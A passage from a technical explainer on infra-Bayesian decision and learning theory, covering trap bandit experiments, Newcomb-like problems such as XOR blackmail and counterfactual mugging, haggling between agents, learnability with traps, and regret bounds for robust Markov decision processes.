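
The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn in this experiment. Even if the first arm gives high rewards for a long time, the agent keeps choosing the second. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct, because whatever sets the chances could be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later.

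The second experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give risky worlds a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01.

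Some of the Bayesian agents are *greedy*, meaning they always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. The others use *Thompson sampling*, meaning they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. In the table, worlds are risky 99% of the time in the first five rows and 1% of the time in the last three.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
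|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy, wrong prior | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson, wrong prior | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Greedy, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
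| Mostly safe | Thompson, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe in a risky world. That arm is then worth 0.7 per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. A wrong pull therefore loses 0.4 in a safe world and 9.6 in a risky one. In a typical risky run, the infra-Bayesian agent made one wrong pull. The greedy agent with the wrong prior made about 64, roughly the expected wait for its first catastrophe, because until then it had almost no evidence that its prior was wrong.

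In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so it could expect to earn about 30 when 70 was available. It could not discover its mistake, because the worse arm behaves the same in both kinds of world.

If these numbers are right, caution gives better results on average when more than one world in 25 is risky. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better avoids that arm if it thinks risky worlds are more than 4% likely. The wrong prior in the experiment was 1%. A Bayesian that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, with the same gains and losses. The two parts of the comparison also differ, because no Bayesian with a wrong prior was tested in the mostly safe worlds. The experiment shows that caution is good protection for an agent that can't tell whether the risk is above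 or below 4%, but not that such an agent needs infra-Bayesianism to be cautious.

Infra-Bayesianism does not require this much caution either. If the agent treated "safe" and "risky" as two laws and gave each a prior probability, the 4% threshold would apply to it too. If it had enough pulls left, it could also accept the risk of testing the better arm for a while, since a few hundred pulls without a catastrophe would be good evidence that the world is safe.

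Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes. The problems are also stateless, so the agent never has to plan several steps ahead. They add that regret still grows linearly, so the agent's average loss per pull doesn't shrink as it gains experience.

### Good luck that no law explains

A maximin agent can also be too careless, as David Matolcsi explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), the technical companion to *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. Infra-Bayesian writers often imagine that the worst case is chosen by an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy but has to obey the law. A policy has low regret under a law if it does nearly as well against Murphy as any policy could.

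Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step when a lamp is on, and loses 0.1 whenever it presses a useless button. Each of its laws gives only a range for the chance that the lamp is on. Consider the policy of never pressing the button, except for as long as the lamp has strictly alternated between on and off since the start. This policy has low regret under every such law:

- If the law sets a minimum chance above zero that the lamp is on, a long alternation is extremely unlikely, so the robot soon stops pressing.
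- If the law allows the lamp to stay off forever, Murphy could make it alternate but has no reason to. The robot would earn an average of 0.4 per step, when Murphy could have held it to 0.

Yet if the robot finds itself in a world where the lamp simply does alternate, it will press the button forever.

Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It expects everything it can't model to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops, the agent concludes that Murphy is trying to trick it into touching the stove. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so they make no sense as a trick, and the guarantee no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid the stove.

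Better laws reduce the problem. Suppose the lamp is on exactly at the steps whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12, which is about 39.2% of steps. The robot may have no law for this pattern, but it may have the law "the lamp is on at every multiple of 4 or 9." Under that law, Murphy can hold the robot to 1/3 per step. If the robot's policy were to press the button whenever it saw the full pattern, Murphy could produce that pattern and hold the robot to 0.292. The policy would therefore have substantial regret under a law on the robot's list, so a robot with low regret can't have that policy. The guarantee works here because the lamp's extra time on that the law doesn't account for, about 0.059 per step, is less than the 0.1 per step the robot would lose by pressing the button.

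One might try to account for the remaining luck with laws such as "everything unrelated to the stove brings at least this much reward on average." Matolcsi asks what period the average would cover. A world in which good and bad streaks keep getting longer will break any law about a fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life makes the law depend on how long the agent lives, and then the agent may be unable to learn it. For example, if the stove burned the agent for the first half of its life and turned things to gold after that, the agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand to find out.

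Matolcsi considers the current guarantees "pretty weak," though better than those of ordinary learning theory. He doubts that theory alone can identify a collection of laws detailed enough to prevent such failures but small enough for a realistic agent.

A respondent to his post argued that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, which it must do to learn. Matolcsi answered that his agent was past that stage, since it had already burned its hand many times, and that it was strange for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee. The respondent then pointed out that low regret allows touching the stove but does not require it. A natural learning algorithm would occasionally pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if the best policy for some plausible hypothesis included doing so.

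The respondent also proposed a stricter standard, which requires the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal with a little random noise added to the true law. This failed because an environment can satisfy two laws at once, one more specific than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. The respondent tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

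## What if the environment responds to the agent's policy?

The environments in the robot's laws respond to its actions. The engineer with a copy of the robot's program can also respond to its policy, because he can predict what the robot will do and place a token accordingly before it moves. A *Newcomb-like problem* is a decision problem in which the environment responds to the agent's policy, for example by predicting it.

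The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

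### One box or two?

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents two arguments from Nozick. The first favors taking one box. An agent that does so probably gets the million, because the predictor probably foresaw the choice, and an agent that takes both probably gets only $1,000 for the same reason. The second favors taking both boxes, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both yields those contents plus $1,000. Aryal and colleagues describe the dilemma as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and *dominance*, the principle of preferring an option that is better in every case.

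*Evidential decision theory* follows the first argument and *causal decision theory* the second. Let $x$ be an action, $s$ a hidden fact that the action can't affect, such as the contents of the opaque box, and $u(x,s)$ the resulting reward. The two theories maximize

$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,u(x,s), \qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,u(x,s).$$

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of $900,000 and two-boxing has an evidential value of $101,000. The causal value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being in the box.

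*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) presents the usual argument for the causal formula, which is that an action under my control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't cause. A defender of the evidential formula can reply that an action is evidence about hidden facts if it is more likely under some of them than under others, regardless of what causes what.

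The evidential theory looks better in Newcomb's problem but worse in other cases. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats, and someone hands you a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and can't infect you, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so under the evidential theory you shouldn't pet it. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of respondents favored two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

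Everitt and colleagues also extended both theories to agents that act many times. They found one natural extension of the causal theory but two of the evidential theory, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence, and these can differ. Suppose the predictor fills the box today according to what the agent will do tomorrow, and today the agent only decides whether to buy a ticket to the room with the boxes. Buying the ticket may give no evidence about what is in the box, while the policy "buy the ticket and then one-box" gives strong evidence.

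### How accurate must the predictor be?

To keep the numbers small, let the opaque box hold 10 or nothing and the transparent box hold 1. The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. The predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with probability $a$, even if the agent tosses a coin to make it. The opaque box is then full with probability $pa + (1-p)(1-a)$, which equals $p(2a-1) + (1-a)$, and the expected reward is

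$$10\,[\,p(2a-1) + (1-a)\,] + (1-p).$$

Moving $p$ from 0 to 1 changes the average payoff by $20a - 11$, so one-boxing is best when $a$ is above 0.55. At $a = 0.9$, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 2. Randomizing never helps, because the average payoff is linear in $p$.

With the original prizes, the threshold is only 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about high stakes. They also suggest that similar problems are common, because employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend. An AI system might be especially easy to predict, since the predictor may have its source code.

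### What trial and error learns

An agent might also learn what works from experience, without settling the philosophical questions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate more and more often. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't notice, and careful driving looks safe and only slightly slower. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, people cut them off.

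In one version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 5, an opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its actual choice. If the agent takes only the opaque box (one-boxes) with probability $p$, that box is full with probability $p$. The agent averages $10p + 5(1-p)$, so it does best by always one-boxing. But for any fixed $p$, taking both boxes yields 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that usually one-boxes and sometimes experiments will learn this and two-box more often. The opaque box is then empty more often, and the learner ends up with 5 per round instead of 10.

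Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's policy settles down, it must be *ratifiable*, which means that every action it takes is optimal given how the environment responds to that same policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. A learner that stops experimenting could still settle on one-boxing, because it would never find out that two-boxing pays more.

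A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, but a learner may fail to reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the traveler will go. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which averages 5 if surviving is worth 10. A learner that always takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional experiments, can never settle on a fair coin. Bell and colleagues found that learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates did settle in a similar problem when the randomness was reduced slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never settle.

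An agent could estimate the reward of each policy instead of each action. Bell and colleagues think this would avoid the failures in principle, but they leave open how practical it is.

### Turning a predictor into ordinary environments

Infra-Bayesianism instead represents a predictor by a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might expect. Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1 needs two environments, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and neither responds to the agent's policy.

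This isn't enough, because an agent that prepares for the worst would assume that the box is empty and take both boxes. Kosoy and Appel's original solution was to add an imaginary state called *Nirvana*, with unlimited reward, which the agent enters whenever it does something the predictor did not expect:

| Prediction | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | Nirvana |
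| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1 |

The worst case is 10 if the agent takes one box and 1 if it takes both, so the maximin rule selects one-boxing. Murphy, the imagined adversary, never chooses an environment that leads to Nirvana if he can avoid it, so he has to predict correctly. Nirvana serves only to rule out mistaken predictions, and the agent doesn't expect to reach it.

A version from 2025 replaces Nirvana with missing probability. When the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the history stops, and the probabilities of the remaining histories add up to less than 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the hypothesis is an affine measure whose constant equals the missing probability, so a contradiction has value 1, the highest possible reward. In AIXI, however, missing probability usually represents death and has value 0.

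Limiting the reward for a contradiction to 1 matters when contradictions are rare. With an unlimited reward, Murphy has to avoid any prediction that the agent might refute. With a reward of 1, he may accept a small chance of a contradiction if the mistaken prediction hurts the agent enough when no contradiction occurs.

The reward for contradictions can also mislead an agent that is too sure of what it will do. Suppose going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but a cosmic ray might flip the agent's decision and leave it with 0. The agent gives probability 0.999 to going left normally and 0.001 to going right because of a cosmic ray. An evidential agent would go left, since it takes going right as proof of a cosmic ray. If an infra-Bayesian agent uses this single distribution, going right contradicts it with probability 0.999 and is therefore worth 0.999, so the agent goes right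 only because it was nearly sure it would go left.

The agent's set should instead contain one distribution for each direction it might intend to go, each with a 0.001 chance that a cosmic ray flips the decision. Going left is then worth 0.4006 and going right 0.5005. The agent still goes right, but now because right is better. More generally, the set should leave the agent's choice open, or the incentive to contradict predictions can outweigh everything else.

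### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal laws

Because a law can differ from policy to policy, it can describe how the environment depends on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. Infra-Bayesian theory distinguishes laws by how much of this dependence they allow.

A law is *causal* if it comes from a set of environments that respond only to actions. The earlier law about the two levers is causal.

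A law is *pseudocausal* if the policy can also rule out histories by refusing to act as they require. In the version where a contradiction gives unlimited reward, this roughly means that what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. If the distribution $\mu$ belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$, the law's set for policy $\pi$, and another policy $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only in situations to which $\mu$ gives probability zero, then $\mu$ must also belong to $\Lambda(\pi')$. When a contradiction gives a reward of only 1, the condition also requires that a mistaken prediction leave the agent at least as well off as a correct one.

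*Acausal* laws allow the outcome to depend on the policy in any way at all, including on choices the agent never gets to make.

Every causal law is pseudocausal, and adding Nirvana turns a pseudocausal law into a causal one. Newcomb's original problem is pseudocausal because the agent always gets to choose between the boxes and can therefore refute any mistaken prediction.

### Blackmail and a coin toss

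In *XOR blackmail*, there is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. An agent that would pay therefore gets the letter only when there are no termites, and an agent that would refuse gets it only when there are.

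An evidential agent pays when it receives the letter, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites. Refusing is the better policy because it costs an average of $10,000, all of it from termites, while paying costs an average of $10,990.

In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential agents see only a $100 loss, so they refuse.

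The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases of both policies. The table gives average dollar outcomes and counts a contradiction as the best outcome in the problem, which is $0 for the blackmail and $10,000 for the coin toss:

| Problem | Policy | Correct prediction | Mistaken prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | −10,990 | 0 | −10,990 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
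| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 4,950 | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

An infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay the blackmailer but pays in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money if a coin lands heads and gives a reward on tails only if it predicts that the agent would pay on heads. The agent plans for the worst case by imagining an adversary, Murphy, who chooses the environment from those the agent considers possible. Murphy never gains by choosing an environment that predicts the agent's policy incorrectly. The agent still pays after seeing heads because its update rule preserves the plan it made before the flip.

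### When both boxes are transparent

The construction can fail if the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor puts 10 in the larger box if he predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Agents that would take only that box get 10, and all others get at most 1. Causal and evidential agents would both take the extra 1 even if they saw the larger box full, so the predictor leaves it empty.

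The infra-Bayesian agent has a different problem. Suppose its policy is to take one box if the larger box is full and both if it is empty. Murphy can wrongly predict that the agent would take both on seeing a full box, and so leave the box empty. The agent then takes both and gets 1, and it can't refute the prediction because it never sees a full box. Its worst case is 1, the same as if it always took both boxes, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy. Unlimited reward for contradictions doesn't help, since no contradiction occurs.

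This problem isn't pseudocausal, but small changes can make it so. For example, the predictor could instead fill the larger box if he predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take only the larger box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. This policy earns 11, and the infra-Bayesian agent finds it. If Murphy leaves the larger box empty, the agent takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction.

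Noise can also help. Suppose the predictor in the first version fills the box 1% of the time even when he expects the agent to take both. If Murphy keeps making the same mistake, each round gives the agent a 1% chance to refute him. His chance of going 500 rounds without being refuted is below 0.7%, so over enough rounds the agent does best by taking one box whenever it sees that the box is full.

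A theorem from 2025 generalizes this to problems that the agent faces repeatedly, with finitely many steps in each round and a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. Such a problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that every worse policy differs from $\pi^*$ in some situation that can arise under the worse policy. For pseudocausal problems, as the agent becomes more patient, the best worst-case reward under the infra-Bayesian law approaches the best expected reward against a predictor who is always right about the policy. Policies that become optimal under the law also become optimal for the original problem.

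The proof depends on how often Murphy can make wrong predictions without causing a contradiction. If a wrong prediction makes $\pi^*$ do worse than it should, the chance of avoiding a contradiction is at most some number $c$ below 1. The chance of avoiding one through $m$ such mistakes is at most $c^m$. Murphy can therefore make only a few of them before a contradiction becomes likely, and a few bad rounds hardly matter to a patient agent.

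The theorem excludes the noiseless full-box problem. "Always take both" is worse than "take one if full, both if empty," but the two policies differ only when the agent sees a full box, which never happens under "always take both." The theorem is also about repeated problems, and the agent can learn the right policy only if its hypotheses include a suitable law.

### Why a causal decision theorist can reject the benchmark

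The theorem measures a policy's success by its average reward when the prediction changes with the policy. A causal decision theorist need not accept this standard, because the agent chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes and can affect only what it takes from them. With the contents fixed, one-boxing always yields 1 less than two-boxing. A one-boxer who gets 10 could have had 11, and a two-boxer who gets 1 would have had nothing by taking one box.

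One-boxers end up richer, but the causal theorist can say they do so because the predictor rewards a certain kind of agent, not because one-boxing is a better choice. Everitt and colleagues note that many philosophers consider two-boxing rational "even if it means you end up poor." Decision theorists also disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. If ratifiability is required, Bell and colleagues' learners reach the right answer in Newcomb's problem.

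The dispute is narrower for someone who designs an agent before the predictor examines it. The designer's choice of policy causes the prediction, so a causal decision theorist would also build a one-boxer. The infra-Bayesian benchmark is a reasonable standard for choosing the agent's policy. But it doesn't settle what a person should do when the boxes are already full or empty, and a theorem that assumes this benchmark can't show that causal decision theory is mistaken.

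### Imprecise beliefs without a verdict

Sets of distributions can also be combined with either causal or evidential decision theory. *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell 2023) starts with an example from the philosopher Jim Joyce. A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10, and a new windshield costs $400. Whether or not the windshield breaks, you are $10 better off if you didn't pay, so not paying dominates paying. But the man will break the windshield with probability 0.9 if you refuse and 0.1 if you pay, so refusing costs $360 on average and paying costs $50. Dominance reasoning fails because the state of the windshield depends on what you do. Paying is the better choice under both decision theories, because it causes the risk of damage to fall.

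A *set of desirable gambles* contains every gamble that the agent prefers to doing nothing. If the agent has a credal set, these are essentially the gambles with a positive expected reward under every distribution in the credal set. The framework normally assumes that the states of the world don't depend on the agent's acts. Blackwell asks whether it can also represent theories in which the agent supposes it performs an act, revises its probabilities, and then calculates the expected reward. In evidential decision theory, the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, while in causal decision theory it considers only what the act would cause.

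One approach keeps the agent's ordinary set of desirable gambles and changes the gamble that represents each act. Blackwell shows that this works exactly when the revision rule is a form of *general imaging*. Such a rule moves each possible world's probability to worlds where the agent performs the act, in proportions that don't depend on the agent's other probabilities. The main versions of causal decision theory meet this condition, but Bayes' rule generally doesn't because it divides by the probability of the act.

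The other approach works for every revision rule. It represents an act by a gamble that pays the act's reward if the agent performs it and nothing otherwise, and it changes the set of distributions instead. For each distribution in the credal set, Blackwell constructs a new one that makes all acts equally likely and gives each state its revised probability under each act. The equal probabilities are artificial, so the resulting set of gambles represents the agent's preferences but not its beliefs. Infra-Bayesian laws with Nirvana involve a similar compromise, because Nirvana is also artificial.

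Blackwell's framework can represent both one-boxers and two-boxers, so it does not help choose between them. Apart from some cases of dominance, it prefers one act to another only if the first is better under every distribution, and otherwise leaves the choice open. This makes it more neutral than infra-Bayesianism but less useful to an agent that has to act.

### Haggling between infra-Bayesian agents

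The environment may also contain other agents that are learning about the agent. The *infra-Bayesian haggling* proposal describes what could happen when two infra-Bayesian agents play the same game repeatedly, without having to share a model of each other.

Each agent has a finite list of partial hypotheses about the other's behavior. It optimistically chooses a hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those its experience hasn't ruled out. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward under that hypothesis until the other agent does something inconsistent with it.

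In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents start with the hypothesis that they can get 3 by exploiting the other. Both defect and get only 1, which refutes both hypotheses, so they move on to hypotheses with lower predicted payoffs. If they lower their demands at similar rates, they may reach hypotheses with predicted payoffs of about 2, which both can get by cooperating.

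The agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play this sequence of moves, the other player will cooperate for as long as I cooperate." With enough passwords of different lengths, two agents should eventually finish entering theirs at the same moment. Neither agent's hypothesis is then refuted, so both agents continue to cooperate.

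An informal argument supports the conjecture that haggling between two agents typically leads close to a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The proposal does include a proof that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least nearly as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to the starting point of a hypothesis, which excludes an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever. The hypotheses specify only which moves are possible, not how probable they are.

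Even under these assumptions, two agents might not cooperate. If one lowers its demands much faster than the other, it may settle for the guaranteed reward of 1 from always defecting. This policy is supported by the hypothesis that the other player may do anything, which no experience can refute.

With three players, haggling can stop too early even if they lower their requests at similar rates. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three begin by asking for 3. When Alice and Bob lower their requests to 2, their hypotheses hold and they stop, although all three would have been better off with (3, 3, 1).

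## What does a regret bound promise, and when can one exist?

The proof about haggling covers only agents that can always get back to where they started. Most theorems about learning need a condition like this, because an agent learning how its world works will make mistakes, and in some worlds it can't recover from them.

To compare agents with different degrees of patience, theorists scale the total reward so that it lies between 0 and 1. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, also between 0 and 1, the total is

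$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the weight. With $\gamma = 0.9999$ they carry 1%, so the agent can spend them on experiments at almost no cost.

A list of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each discount factor $\gamma$ such that, for every hypothesis on the list, the regret of $\pi_\gamma$ goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The hypotheses can be ordinary environments or laws. The regret under a law is the highest lower expectation that any policy achieves, minus the lower expectation of the agent's policy. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this property "non-anytime" learnability, because the agent may use a different policy for each discount factor.

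### A first move that decides everything

Even a list of two environments can be unlearnable. In an environment that Gelb takes from Marcus Hutter, going left on the first move leads to heaven, where the agent earns 1 at every step forever, and going right leads to hell, where it earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two directions. If a policy goes left first with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second, so at least one of these is 1/2 or more, however patient the agent is.

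A Bayesian agent still has a best policy here. If it assigns the original environment a probability of 0.4, it goes right and earns 0.6 on average. But it gets its first evidence only after its first move, which is too late to use it.

Hell is a *trap* for this agent. Whether something is a trap in this sense depends on the agent's list of hypotheses as well as the environment, since an agent whose only hypothesis is the original environment goes left.

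Infra-Bayesianism doesn't help, because an ordinary environment is a law whose sets each contain a single distribution. The same two environments therefore form an unlearnable list of laws. The agent could merge them into one law, "one of these two is true," but this only lowers the benchmark. Either first move might lead to hell, so each has a lower expectation of 0 and therefore no regret. Tossing a coin that the environment can't foresee raises the lower expectation to 1/2, but the agent still ends up in hell half the time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of them, "most notably death."

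### Lists that an agent can learn

Mistakes with temporary consequences don't prevent learning. If a wrong first move deprives the agent of all reward for 1,000 steps, the agent loses about 63% of the total when $\gamma = 0.999$, but only 1% when $\gamma = 0.99999$. Learnability is defined in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so it can be of little use for a robot whose battery lasts 1,000 steps.

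Lists of bandits are always learnable if each lever's chances never depend on the past. The robot can learn by usually pulling the lever with the best average so far and trying the others more and more rarely, without ever stopping. Matolcsi shows that this also works when each hypothesis gives only a credal set for each lever. Suppose the true law guarantees an average of at least 0.6 from the left lever. In the long run, the left lever's average almost certainly won't fall much below 0.6, so the robot will prefer the right lever only while the right lever's average is higher. Murphy can make the right lever look good and then spoil it, but its average will fall and the robot will return to the left lever.

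A list of environments is also learnable if each environment has finitely many hidden states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the hypotheses are laws, the agent must be able to do this whatever Murphy does. An infinite list is learnable if its hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every finite part of it is learnable. The agent prepares for only the first few hypotheses, and a more patient agent prepares for more of them.

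### Regret against a partial model

Learnability doesn't specify how much an agent loses in a given number of rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a regret that measures this loss. In each round the agent picks an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$, and earns a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A *model* $M$ describes a single round by assigning each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. An environment is consistent with $M$ if the next outcome always follows some distribution in $M(a)$. This distribution may change from round to round and may depend on everything the agent has done.

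The maximin value of the model is the highest average reward that a single action guarantees:

$$v(M) = \max_a \min_{p \in M(a)} E_p[r(a,o)].$$

The regret of policy $\pi$ against $M$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \left( T\,v(M) - E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \right).$$

Suppose that under the model, the left lever pays a token with probability at least 0.6 and the right lever could do anything. The maximin value is 0.6 per round, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 600 tokens. A robot that tries the right lever 50 times and otherwise pulls left averages 570 tokens in the worst environment consistent with the model, so its regret is 30. If the left lever actually pays with probability 0.9, the robot averages at least 855 tokens and beats the benchmark. A robot can't beat the benchmark on average under ordinary regret,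 where the rival knows the environment exactly.

This definition avoids traps because the model's guarantee is the same in every round, whatever happened before. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a similar benchmark as the value of a game in which the agent picks an arm and an adversary then picks a distribution from that arm's set. A round can also be a whole episode of many steps, with the agent's policy for the episode as the "action" and the resulting history as the "outcome".

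### Profiting from a friendly world

The benchmark assumes the worst that the model allows, but an agent with low regret against many models can do much better than this in a world that isn't hostile. The definition implies that in an environment $\theta$,

$$E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \ge T\,v(M) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T)$$

for every model $M$ that $\theta$ is consistent with. There may be many such models, and the inequality holds for all of them at once, including the one with the highest value.

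Suppose the left lever always pays with probability 0.8, and the robot's list contains the models "left pays with probability at least 0.1," "at least 0.2," and so on up to "at least 0.9." Eight of the nine are true. If the robot's regret against each model is at most 500 over 10,000 rounds, the bound for the 0.1 model guarantees an expected total of at least 500 tokens, while the bound for the 0.8 model guarantees at least 7,500. The robot can therefore keep the more cautious models on its list and still have the 7,500-token guarantee.

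The bound is high only if a true model on the agent's list has a high value, though. Luck that no model describes, such as the lamp that happened to alternate, doesn't raise the bound.

### Tigers and coarse models

Many problems have *states* that the agent's actions change. In a Markov decision process, the current state $s$ and the action $a$ determine a probability distribution $T(s,a)$ over the next state. In a *robust Markov decision process*, $T(s,a)$ is a credal set, and the next state may come from any distribution in it. Infra-Bayesian texts call this a supra-MDP.

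Gelb's example is a group that protects a population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either extant or extinct, and extinction is permanent. Each year the group can pay for anti-poaching measures or do nothing. With the measures, the chance of extinction is 0.06 per year. Without them, the chance depends on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure. The group estimates the chance at 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and at 0.08 if it is 50%, so it uses the whole range between them.

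Suppose that a year with tigers is worth 1, the measures cost 0.1 a year, and the plan covers five years. The group can work backwards from the last year, when the measures bring no benefit within the plan, so it does nothing and the year is worth 1. In the fourth year, the measures give $1 - 0.1 + 0.94 \times 1 = 1.84$, while doing nothing gives $1 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$ in the worst case. Repeating this for the earlier years, the group pays for the measures in each of the first four years, and the plan is worth 4.07. Doing nothing for all five years is worth between 3.36 and 4.26. If the group knew that connectivity would stay at 50%, it would do nothing and get 4.26, which is 0.19 more than the cautious plan gives.

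The real population has far more than two states. Prey, weather and the position of each animal all matter, and connectivity changes with them. But the two-state model can still be true of this finer world. Let $c$ be the function that maps each detailed state to "extant" or "extinct." For a coarse state $\tilde s$, we take every detailed state $s$ with $c(s) = \tilde s$, find the chances of each coarse state next year, and put all of these distributions in one set:

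$$\tilde T(\tilde s, a) = \text{closed convex hull of } \{\,c_*T(s,a) : c(s) = \tilde s\,\}.$$

Here $c_*T(s,a)$ is the detailed distribution with its states grouped by $c$. The detailed process always satisfies this coarse model, so the coarse model's guarantees also hold in the detailed world, as long as the rewards depend only on the coarse state. The group can rely on the 4.07 without knowing how prey affects connectivity.

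The guarantee fails if the set is too narrow. If the measures worked less well than the group thought, the model would be false and the plan could be worth less than 4.07. A group that didn't know the ranges couldn't learn them by experimenting on its only population, because an experiment could lead to extinction, which is a trap. Regret bounds for robust decision processes therefore often assume that the process runs in *episodes* and returns to its starting state after each one.

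### Competing with hindsight

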